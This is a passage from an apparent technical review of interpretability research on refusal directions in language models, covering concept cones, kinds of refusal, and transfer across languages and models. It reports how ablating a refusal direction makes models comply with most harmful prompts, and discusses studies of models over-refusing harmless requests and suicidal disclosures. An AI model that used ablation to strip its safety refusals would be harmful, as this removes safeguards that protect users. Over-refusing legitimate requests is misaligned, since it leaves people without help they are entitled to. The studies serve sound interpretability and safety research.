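Adding the secondary directions did not induce refusal well. The second one made the 8-billion-parameter model refuse some harmless requests but soon led to nonsense, and the others had almost no effect. Winninger is unsure whether this reflects how the model represents refusal or a mistake in the implementation.

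Size alone probably doesn't explain why one direction failed, because Wollschläger and colleagues obtained 76% compliance by ablating one direction in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a non-reasoning model. The chain of thought may let a reasoning model reach a refusal in other ways. The two studies also used different prompts and judges.

### How one direction can suffice when many work

The two-dimensional example from the earlier sections shows that these findings are compatible. The harmful mean was (4, 3) and the harmless mean was (1, −1). Suppose the later layers use only the projection onto (0.6, 0.8), and the model refuses whenever this projection is above 2.6. Without intervention, the projection is 4.8 for the harmful mean and −0.2 for the harmless mean.

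The table shows what happens to this number after ablating each of four unit directions from the harmful mean, or adding five units of it to the harmless mean:

| Direction | Harmful mean after ablation | Harmless mean after addition |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| (0, 1) | 2.4 | 3.8 |

All four directions remove refusal when ablated and induce it when added. So does every direction between the horizontal and vertical axes, and ablating any of them from the harmless mean leaves the number well below 2.6. This quarter of the plane is therefore a two-dimensional concept cone, even though refusal depends on a single number. The steering dimensionality is 1, because ablating (0.6, 0.8) alone brings the number to zero.

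The same thing can happen in more dimensions. If a model uses only one direction, n perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of 1/√n with it. That is 0.71 for two vectors, 0.50 for four and 0.45 for five. Every combination in the cone is at least this close to the model's direction.

The edges of such a cone get weaker as the number of dimensions increases, which resembles what Wollschläger and colleagues observed. Ablating several of its perpendicular vectors would also remove more of the direction that matters than ablating just one. A single underlying quantity could therefore explain both the cones and the benefit of combining directions.

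More than one direction can control refusal. Joad and colleagues added directions for different kinds of refusal and found that they had similar effects, even though these directions typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. A single direction is still enough to control safety refusals in many of the models researchers have tested, though not in the larger Qwen3 models.

It is unclear whether a model's decision to refuse depends on a single internal quantity. The best evidence that it doesn't is that ablating the first independent direction in Gemma 2 2B removed some refusals while barely changing how strongly the difference-in-means direction was present. But the difference in means is only an estimate of whatever the later layers use. If the estimate is imperfect, both directions could still affect the same quantity.

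### Directions that emerge during safety training

Researchers can also look for several directions by studying how safety training changes a model's activations, rather than by optimising directions to change its replies. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training to refuse disguised harmful requests, such as those presented as fiction or role-play. They then compared its activations on the training prompts before and after this training.

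At each layer, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the activation after training from the activation x before it:

predicted activation = Wx + b

Here W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every activation unchanged. They therefore decomposed W − I into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much each contributes to the change.

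The change had few dimensions. With ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change in the first ten layers, and the number of directions needed to account for it peaked around layer 20. In later layers, the direction that accounted for the largest share of the change predicted well whether the model would refuse.

Some smaller directions also predicted refusal, though they were almost perpendicular to the usual refusal direction. This evidence is weaker, because Pan and colleagues reported the best of the first 100 directions at each layer, and one of 100 may do well partly by chance.

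To interpret the directions, the researchers estimated which words in a prompt contributed most to each one. The largest direction responded mainly to harmful subject matter. Smaller ones responded to words that set up fictional scenarios, such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", or to features of role-play prompts. By the same kind of estimate, the largest direction at layer 14 contributed about five times as much to the largest direction at layer 25 as any of the smaller ones they examined. The direction for fictional scenarios contributed negatively, making refusal less likely.

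Removing one of the smaller directions stopped the model from refusing one kind of disguised request but not others. Removing the largest direction at layer 25 left it unable to refuse. This suggests that several features of a prompt contribute to one main direction, which would explain why researchers can influence refusal in many places and still find one direction that controls most of it.

The smaller directions also affected the main one. When Pan and colleagues suppressed most of them, the model refused less, and the projection of harmful prompts on the main direction moved further from the values for harmless prompts. The intervention may therefore have disrupted the model rather than making it represent harmful prompts as harmless.

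The method finds only what the extra training changed. The starting model was already a chat model, so the method would miss any refusal mechanism that the model had and the training did not change.

### Does the search find the model's own mechanism?

Gradient descent selects for any vector that produces the target responses, whether or not that direction normally determines if the model refuses. A vector found this way may therefore be part of the model's own refusal mechanism, or may only be another way to induce the same behaviour.

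Adding different vectors can have the same effect, because later layers may ignore part of a vector. If they use only the projection on (0.6, 0.8), they ignore the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). Adding (3, 4) raises the projection by 5, and so does adding (7, 1), which is (3, 4) plus five units of the ignored direction. The two vectors are 45 degrees apart, but no test that adds them to the model's activations could distinguish them.

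*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a general version of this for small interventions. If at least one direction has no effect on later layers, infinitely many vectors have the same effect on the output. The paper's experiments with five traits, such as politeness, support the proof less well. Adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector barely changed the measured traits. But when the two vectors were equally long, the random one changed the Qwen model's next-token scores by 85% to 105% as much as steering did, so these directions clearly did affect later layers.

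Ablation can narrow down the candidate directions. In the same example, ablating the direction of (3, 4) from the harmful mean lowers its projection on (0.6, 0.8) from 4.8 to 0, while ablating the direction of (7, 1) lowers it only to 1.7. This is a good reason to train and test a direction with both interventions.

However, ablation can prevent refusal by changing entries that had no part in the model's original decision. Suppose that the horizontal entry is high for harmful prompts but does not affect later layers, while the vertical entry can affect them but is always 0 without ablation. A harmful prompt has the activation (4, 0). Ablating the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) turns this into (2, −2). If a negative vertical entry prevents refusal, the ablation will succeed.

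*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports this kind of illusion for a related intervention, which copies the component along a learned direction from one run of a model into another. The copied component activated an otherwise dormant pathway. The illusion also occurred with 100-dimensional subspaces, so adding dimensions does not prevent it. Other researchers dispute whether the pathway was dormant.

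An optimised direction can also have a larger effect than anything the model does on its own. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares copying one learned direction with copying the whole activation. In one example, switching from one input to another changes the activation by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two entries. Copying the whole change raises the output by 1. Copying only the component along (0.92, 0.38) changes the activation by about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.2, because it also changes the second entry, which switching inputs leaves the same.

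In their experiments on 14 models, directions trained with cross-entropy often had a larger effect than the whole activation. Most of this excess disappeared when they instead trained the directions to match the model's normal effect. Their tasks did not involve refusal, but the refusal search also uses cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a stronger effect. So a higher compliance rate would not show that a learned direction is closer to the model's own mechanism than the difference in means is.

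Finding further directions perpendicular to the first doesn't settle the question either. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) analyses vectors trained one after another in this way. If a model responded equally strongly in every direction, the best first vector would achieve the whole target effect, and a perpendicular one would add nothing. When the response is stronger along some directions than others, several perpendicular vectors can be useful for the same target.

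Researchers can also check whether a direction is active when they don't intervene on the model, by comparing projections onto it for ordinary prompts the model refuses and ordinary prompts it answers. The difference in means passes this check automatically on the prompts used to compute it if the model refuses all the harmful ones and answers all the harmless ones. A direction trained only on its effects might not pass, so researchers need to measure its projections separately. Even if it passes, the later layers may not use it.

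## Does one direction cover every kind of refusal?

A single direction only partly covers the different kinds of refusal. Adding almost any refusal direction makes a model refuse more requests of every kind, but an ablation that removes safety refusals often leaves other refusals in place. Chat models also decline requests because they lack an ability, don't know the answer, can't tell what the user wants, or mistake something harmless for something dangerous. The usual contrast set has few such cases. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, for example, takes its harmful prompts from four collections of overtly harmful requests and its harmless ones from Alpaca.

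### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad and colleagues compared directions from 11 sets of prompts in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. The sets come from four public benchmarks (WildGuardMix, SorryBench, CoCoNot and XSTest) and cover four reasons for refusing:

- safety and policy (six sets), such as requests for help with crimes, for hate speech, or for professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give
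- missing capability (two sets), such as requests to transcribe an audio file, or questions that treat the model as a person
- unclear requests (two sets), which leave out necessary information or have no definite answer
- over-refusal (one set), intended to represent harmless requests that models wrongly refuse

The last label is doubtful because, according to the paper, the refusal side of this set consists of XSTest's unsafe prompts, which would make it another safety set.

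For each set, the researchers subtracted the average activation on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts that the model should decline. They describe cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between the resulting directions as typical. In Gemma, the median of the 55 pairs is 0.57, but individual pairs range from −0.06 to 0.92. These are five of the 11 sets:

| | WildGuard safety | CoCoNot safety | Crime | Missing ability | Incomplete request |
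|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard safety | 1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| CoCoNot safety | 0.66 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Crime | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Missing ability | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Incomplete request | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1 |

Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences. Directions from different samples of the same set had average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, although samples from the smallest sets inevitably share many prompts.

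Some of the differences between refusal directions may come from the benchmarks used. The CoCoNot safety direction is slightly closer to CoCoNot's missing-ability direction (0.69) than to the WildGuard safety direction (0.66). All three use harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, so only the two CoCoNot directions also contain any general difference in wording or length between the two benchmarks. Joad and colleagues found that every set of prompts covered many topics, but the wording could still differ between benchmarks.

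### Adding the directions

The steering test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. At the strengths reported in the main results, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Results were similar for Llama and Qwen, except that the direction for incomplete requests barely changed Qwen's refusal rates.

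Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control knob. But at these strengths most of the rates are close to 100%, which hides differences between directions. At a strength of 30 instead of 100, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 92% of harmful and 38% of harmless prompts, while the one for professional advice made it refuse 98% and 82%. (The tests at lower strengths are hard to reconcile with the main results. At a strength of 10, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of harmless prompts, although the unmodified model should refuse 50%.)

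As with concept cones, a single underlying quantity could explain these similar effects, even for the nearly perpendicular pair at −0.06. The steering results therefore don't show whether different kinds of refusal have separate mechanisms.

The directions did change how the model explained its refusals. A judge model sorted replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction by the reason they gave. The table shows the most common result and its share:

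| Direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | Missing ability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Missing ability | Missing ability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Missing ability, 84% |
| Incomplete request | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| WildGuard safety | Safety, 100% | Safety, 80% | Safety, 100% |

A model steered along the first direction, for instance, answered a question about how to steal money from an old lady by saying that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. In Gemma, the reason given for refusing usually matched the prompts used to find the direction, but in Llama the match was much weaker.

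### What ablation removes

The main ablation results suggest that directions from single sets rarely work for refusals in general, while a "round-robin" direction, built from prompts in all 11 sets, removes 69.5% to 87.1% of them. The detailed results in the paper's appendix don't support the second figure. The table gives the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model no longer refused after ablation:

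| Source of the direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard safety set | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Crime set | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Round-robin, as reported in the main results | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |
| Round-robin, average of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Round-robin, best sample | 63.8 | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| Curated WildGuardMix prompts | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Short questions with clear refusals, average of five samples | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
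| Short questions with clear refusals, best sample | 63.4 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The main figure for Qwen matches the result for the curated prompts, which all come from one benchmark. The figures for Llama and Gemma match the results for the best sample of short questions. In every model, a direction built by simply taking three prompts from each set removed, on average, fewer than half of the refusals.

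Mixing different kinds of refusal therefore doesn't explain why a direction is effective. The WildGuard safety set and the curated prompts come from the same benchmark, yet their directions removed 1.8% and 75.8% of refusals in Gemma, respectively. The harmless prompts may matter too, since all the more successful directions used the curated set's harmless half. The experiment didn't vary the harmful and harmless prompts separately, so it can't show which made the difference.

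The weak results for single sets also cannot show that different kinds of refusal require different directions. In Gemma, ablating the WildGuard safety direction removed only 2.5% of safety and policy refusals. Because this direction failed even on the kind of refusal it came from, its failure on other kinds is weak evidence about whether they share a mechanism.

In the text, Joad and colleagues also describe ablating a "safety-derived" direction, but they don't identify it. After this ablation, Gemma refused 0% to 15% of the safety and policy prompts but 34% to 45% of prompts that were unclear or beyond its abilities. The direction is probably not the WildGuard safety direction in the table, which had almost no effect on Gemma. They also report that over-refusal dropped towards zero, but Gemma had already answered the harmless prompts in this test before the ablation, so there was no over-refusal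 to remove.

In Gemma, ablating the curated direction removed 95.7% of safety and policy refusals but only 25.0% of refusals for missing abilities or unclear requests. The gap was smaller in Qwen (92.4% against 75.7%) and in Llama (64.5% against 53.3%). Different kinds of refusal thus seem to share a component, but how much they depend on it varies between models.

### Shared and specialised features

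Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to explain the overlap. They propose that all refusals share a core of features and that each kind adds some of its own. Different directions would then be different mixtures of the same features. Suppose two features promote refusal. One set of prompts activates them with strengths 3 and 1, and another with strengths 1 and 3. If the features are perpendicular, the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, but adding either one promotes refusal.

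The researchers measured the core by listing the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused from answered prompts in each set. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. Other features were more specialised, such as those for harassment, stock tips or translating audio.

The core may be smaller than this count suggests. Each prompt contributes only one token, and few of the 16,384 features are active at any token, so fewer than 1,000 may have distinguished the groups. Features that never fire all score zero, so if the software breaks ties by feature number, it would fill the rest of every list with the same inactive features. Counting only features with positive scores would avoid this problem.

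Steering with the ten highest-ranked features from each set provides better evidence. In Gemma, it raised refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had much weaker effects. The results in Llama were less uniform. Features from the crime set made Llama refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones.

A feature's meaning is also uncertain. GPT-4 labelled one shared feature as a response to requests for harmful public messages when given examples from all the benchmarks, but as a response to requests for unsupported media when given only CoCoNot examples. The core may therefore contain features with several uses.

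### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal seems to have one or more directions of its own. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* compares harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused with those it answered. The requests included tasks such as translating a sentence that mentions something dangerous. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the usual harmful-versus-harmless direction at layer 17, and it varied between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Ablating the usual direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than it reduced over-refusals.

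Joad and colleagues found even less overlap in Gemma, where the corresponding cosine similarity was about 0.10. Some of this gap may be noise, because estimates of the over-refusal direction from separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the usual direction.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. This kind of refusal is hard to compare with safety refusal because the prompts usually differ in topic and wording. Son, Kim and colleagues therefore built 213 groups of four similar prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026). One prompt in a group might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, which no one can know, and another for the number of a real person whose privacy the model should protect. The other two are close variants that the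 model should answer. They studied three chat models and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

The researchers computed a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the activations on the answerable variants. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, well above the 0.13 to 0.31 between the WildGuard safety direction and the directions for missing abilities and unclear requests. The matched prompts may be one reason for the higher similarity, since they remove many unrelated differences, but the studies also cover different refusals and choose layers differently.

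Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on their common direction. This isn't further evidence of a shared mechanism. They define the common direction as the one halfway between the two, so the projection follows from the cosine similarity c:

projection = √((1 + c) / 2)

Even two perpendicular directions would have a projection of 0.71.

Son and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish refused prompts from their answerable variants. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, about the same as on safety refusals. Probes trained on knowledge refusals were 95% to 96% accurate on knowledge refusals but only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals also depend on signals that a question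 has no supported answer.

A single shared scale could also produce this asymmetry. Suppose that along one direction, answerable knowledge questions score 0 and unanswerable ones 8, while harmless versions of the safety prompts score 5 and harmful ones 7. A probe trained on the safety prompts would have a cut-off of 6, which also separates the knowledge questions. A probe trained on the knowledge questions would have a cut-off of 4 and classify all the safety prompts as refusals. Comparing how well each probe ranks the prompts, instead of its accuracy at one cut-off, would distinguish the two explanations.

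Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning the model first commits to refusing and later specifies a reason. In the final layer, the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and suppresses words such as "sure". The difference between the two directions separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The component specific to knowledge refusals also becomes much stronger near the end of the network. However, the asymmetry between the probes appears in early layers, so the model represents some differences between the two kinds of refusal well before it selects its output words.

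Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the answerable prompts, though the effect was small in Gemma. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these steering tests only added directions to answerable prompts. The tests therefore don't show whether either kind of refusal depends on the shared component. That paper also covers ambiguous questions and likewise finds partly overlapping directions.

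### When users disclose suicidal thoughts

Some models refuse to engage when a user tells them about suicidal thoughts, even though the user is usually looking for support, not harmful instructions. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether these refusals involve the usual refusal direction. They built a direction for each of six open models from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything related to suicide or self-harm. They measured how well each direction predicted which social-media posts its model would refuse to engage with.

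Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused post has a higher projection on the direction than a randomly chosen post that the model engaged with. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For explicit refusals, the AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini.

The evidence from the other models is limited because they rarely refused. Two had too few refusals to test. In Gemma-3-27B, the direction scored 0.94 on the one dataset with enough explicit refusals. Under a broader definition of refusal that included any failure to engage, the direction in gpt-oss-20b scored 0.83 on one dataset but 0.49, no better than guessing, on another.

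Ablation showed that the direction contributes to these refusals in the two models that refused most often. On sets of posts that included every post the model had refused, ablating the direction cut the rate of any refusal from 30–39% to below 1% in Llama and from 35–40% to 10–19% in Phi-4-mini. Ablating a random direction had much less effect.

But the replies often got worse. A judge model checked each reply for 29 possible problems, including inattention to the person's distress and inaccurate information. On Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one problem rose from 44.7% to 71.4% in Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% in Llama. The models also became less likely to acknowledge the risk of suicide.

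Instructions written with clinicians reduced both refusals and problems in the replies. Goel and colleagues then reversed the change these instructions had caused along Phi-4-mini's refusal direction. On the Reddit posts, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a problem, far fewer than without the instructions. The direction therefore influences whether this model engages with a disclosure, but it doesn't account for how well the model responds.

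### When an image lacks the answer

Models that process images should also decline when the image doesn't contain the answer. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, studied this kind of refusal in three models, using harmless questions that nobody could answer from the image. They computed each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activation on questions it answered from its average activation on questions it refused. Both sets of questions had the same mix of question types.

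The researchers added the direction under seven conditions. One had no extra instruction, and the other six had one of three instructions placed either before or after the question. Refusals increased in all 21 combinations of model and condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. Between 43% and 82% of the new refusals cited insufficient evidence, and very few cited safety. A random direction and one built from shuffled labels produced no clear increase in the two conditions where the researchers tried them.

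The models refused none of 704 requests to describe images after the direction was added. By contrast, models in the 11-set study refused nearly all harmless prompts, but the intervention there was much stronger. Requests to describe a picture are also easy to tell apart from unanswerable questions. The main results don't compare this direction with one built from harmful prompts, so they don't show whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism.

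Instructions had larger effects than the direction. Telling the models to refuse when the evidence was insufficient increased refusals by 19 to 45 points, while an instruction about harmful requests changed them by −2 to +13 points. Some extra training methods raised refusal rates above 80% even without an instruction. But with some of these methods, up to a third of the replies both refused and tried to answer, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean the models had become better at noticing missing evidence.

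### How the choice of prompts determines the direction

A difference in means contains everything that differs on average between two groups of prompts, and the usual contrast set combines at least two differences. This follows from splitting the subtraction into two steps:

(refused harmful − answered harmless) = (refused harmful − answered harmful) + (answered harmful − answered harmless)

The first difference on the right is between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered. The second is between harmful and harmless prompts, all of which it answered. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.47 to 0.68 between the usual direction and the first difference alone, depending on the prompts used.

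Researchers can choose their groups to isolate the difference they want to study. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses only the first difference for its refusal vector, computed from 2,500 harmful prompts. It then builds a second vector by comparing refusals that offer an explanation or an alternative with bare refusals. Because both groups are refusals, this vector should capture how a model refuses rather than whether it does. But even refused and answered harmful prompts can differ in other ways, since the refused ones may be more explicit or more dangerous.

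In another test, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts used to compute a direction, keeping their topic but calling for a different kind of refusal. They recomputed the direction from the new prompts and added it while Gemma answered 50 harmful requests. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, replies citing missing abilities rose from 6 without steering to 26. Rewriting other prompts as safety requests raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect, perhaps because the requests were still recognisably harmful.

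*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) studies refusals of politically sensitive questions. In one model, the direction for these refusals overlapped very little with the safety direction. A direction built from many sensitive topics had a weaker effect than one built from the specific topic under test.

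## Does a refusal direction carry over to other languages and other models?

A refusal direction found in one language usually works in other languages within the same model, provided the model reliably refuses in the first language. A direction can also carry over between a chat model and the base model it was trained from. Between models trained separately, researchers first have to translate the direction from one model's coordinates into the other's.

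### Testing one language's direction in others

Wang and colleagues built a list of refusal words for each of 14 languages and used translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts in all of them. When they ablated the English direction while models answered 572 harmful prompts per language, compliance rose in every language. They then took directions from German, Chinese and Thai and ablated each one in three models. With each direction, compliance approached or exceeded 90% in the languages where the models normally refuse.

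Adding a direction worked across languages as well. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B complied with none of the harmful prompts in most languages.

Yoruba was the main exception. Gemma-2-9B complied with about 57% of the Yoruba prompts before any intervention. Ablating the English refusal direction raised this rate to 87%, but adding the direction lowered it only to 28%.

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that the directions from different languages are nearly parallel. Some of this similarity may arise because translated prompts share topics as well as harmfulness, but shared topics alone would not explain why ablating one language's direction stops refusals in another.

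### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

All three of the non-English source languages were ones in which the models usually refuse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, for which models have much less training text. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate in each language, first without intervention and then after ablating a direction from each source language:

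| Source of the ablated direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The raw rates for Bashkir and Tajik prompts are misleading because the model answered most of them anyway. Ivanova therefore divides each increase by the largest increase possible:

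normalised effect = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Ablating the English refusal direction has a normalised effect of 0.81 on Bashkir prompts, compared with 0.13 for the Belarusian direction. Ablating the Bashkir direction makes the model comply less often, so its effect is negative.

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language. The table supports this better for Bashkir than for Tajik. Ablating the Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian (a normalised effect of 0.63) and raised it from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. The experiment did not include a random direction for comparison, so it is unclear how much of these increases is specific to the Tajik direction.

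The weak results for Bashkir may come partly from how the direction was chosen. At layer 30, where the English direction came from, the Bashkir and English directions were almost perpendicular, but they were more similar in layers 35 to 40. The model also refused few Bashkir prompts, which left little data for selecting a direction. The translations add some uncertainty too, because Ivanova relied on knowledge of related languages to check them, and this check was weakest for Bashkir.

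### Shared detection, uneven refusal

A model can refuse a request in one language and answer it in another, even if the languages share a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measure this separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when they overlap.

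In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. Yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful prompts in German, compared with 82.9% in Yoruba. Separation, at least by this measure, therefore cannot fully explain the difference in compliance.

The groups may also remain separate but both shift. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the model refuses when the projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is above 2.6, and the averages are 4.8 for harmful prompts and −0.2 for harmless ones. Suppose the averages in another language are 2.0 and −3.0. The groups are still 5 units apart along the same direction, so a probe with a cut-off of −0.5 would distinguish them as well as before. But the average harmful prompt is now below 2.6, so the model answers it.

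Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts was 87.9% in languages with plentiful training text and 43.9% in those with little. They computed one direction from ten of the well-resourced languages. Projections onto it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the other languages, including some in which the model usually complied with harmful prompts.

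Harmful prompts in the low-resource languages had lower average projections onto the refusal direction. Adding the direction restored many refusals, but these languages needed more of it, and some prompts still got an answer.

Aziz and colleagues then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each such language to adjust a classifier's cut-off. They added the direction when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and ablated it otherwise. The gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts grew from about 34 points to 54.5 points. This is good evidence that the model already contained the information needed to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, since its weights had not changed.

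Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, also found that harmful-versus-harmless directions were similar across languages in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the directions had cosine similarities of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between those languages and English. The difference vector was longer in English (37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages), so harmful prompts stood out more in English.

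Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer sends a token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use best predicted harmful prompts. English shared five to seven of these experts with each Indian language in the middle of the network, but at most two by the last layer. The model may therefore detect harm in a shared way but turn it into a refusal through parts that differ between languages.

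Adding the shared harm direction at every step of generation turned 65% of the tested harmful replies into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction. Adding the harm direction made the model refuse only 4% of harmless prompts. The direction computed from refused and answered replies was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction and did not reliably cause refusal. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same loss of shared experts and also complied more often in Indian languages than in English.

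### Where shared detection may break down

The evidence is less consistent for languages with the least training text. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 18 languages in three models and found that probes for harm performed close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Yoruba and used two of the same models, found that harm detection stayed well above chance in every language they tested.

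The choice of prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Ifebi and colleagues made each harmless prompt by replacing the harmful phrase in a harmful prompt, so each pair had the same structure and similar length. Aziz and colleagues used everyday instructions as their harmless prompts, so their direction may partly reflect differences in topic and style. They also measured in middle layers, while Ifebi and colleagues' probes performed worst in late layers.

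Ifebi and colleagues also compared the subspaces their probes used in English and in other languages. The angles between them were 40 to 65 degrees for well-resourced languages and close to 90 degrees for the least-resourced ones. This seems to conflict with other studies, which found nearly parallel directions, but the probes may exaggerate the difference. With 770 prompts and thousands of dimensions, many probes can separate the same two groups, so even two probes for the same language could point in quite different directions.

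The same study searched for additional refusal directions, as in a concept cone. The first direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in English and, on average, in the other languages. The next four barely separated them outside English, and some reversed the order of the two groups, even though the search rewarded directions that worked in every language. This suggests that only the first direction carries over. But the search measured how far each direction separated the activations, and did not test whether any of the five controls refusal in another language.

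### Why a direction cannot simply be copied to another model

A model uses the same activation coordinates for every language, but two separately trained models use different ones, because rotating a model's whole activation space can leave its behavior unchanged.

Suppose a second model represents prompts exactly as the two-dimensional example does, except that everything is turned by 90 degrees:

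| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| Harmless mean | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Difference | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |

If a researcher copies the vector (3, 4) into the second model, the vector is perpendicular to that model's own refusal direction. Both of the second model's means project to 1.4 on the copied direction, so that direction does not separate the two groups. Rotating the vector by 90 degrees first would solve the problem.

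Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tried copying a direction between two very different models. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. Each token can use information from the whole prompt, including later words, so researchers can also get a working refusal direction from the template tokens before the user's request.

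In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained mainly on English and Chinese, refusal directions transferred well between the two languages. The share of replies that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from nearly 100% to 31% when the researchers ablated the English direction on Chinese prompts, and to 9% when they ablated the Chinese one on English prompts. The English direction had no measurable effect when they copied it into Llama-3-8B.

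Shnaidman and colleagues take the failure of copying a refusal direction between models as evidence that safety representations depend on the architecture. However, copying would also fail if two models represented refusal identically but used different axes. One has to align the axes first to find out whether the representations differ.

### Fitting a map from paired activations

Researchers can align two models by running the same prompts through both. Each prompt then gives a pair of activations, x in the source model and y in the target model. The simplest approach is to find the matrix W that makes Wx as close as possible to y:

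minimise Σ ‖Wx − y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The sum runs over the prompts, and the last term penalizes large entries in W. The researcher then multiplies the source model's refusal direction by W to get a direction for the target model.

But W is very flexible. In two dimensions, we can choose a matrix that sends (4, 3) and (1, −1) to any two points. W will therefore send their difference to the target's own refusal direction, even if the models have nothing else in common. The researcher would then mistake a direction recreated from the target's own activations for a transferred one.

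A rotation is fitted to minimise the same error but is much more constrained, because it must preserve every length and angle. It can match both means in the example only if the target's means also have lengths of 5 and 1.41 and a cosine similarity of 0.141. A rotation can still turn any one direction into any other, so a single good match would prove little. It would be more informative if the same rotation also worked on prompts that were not used to fit it.

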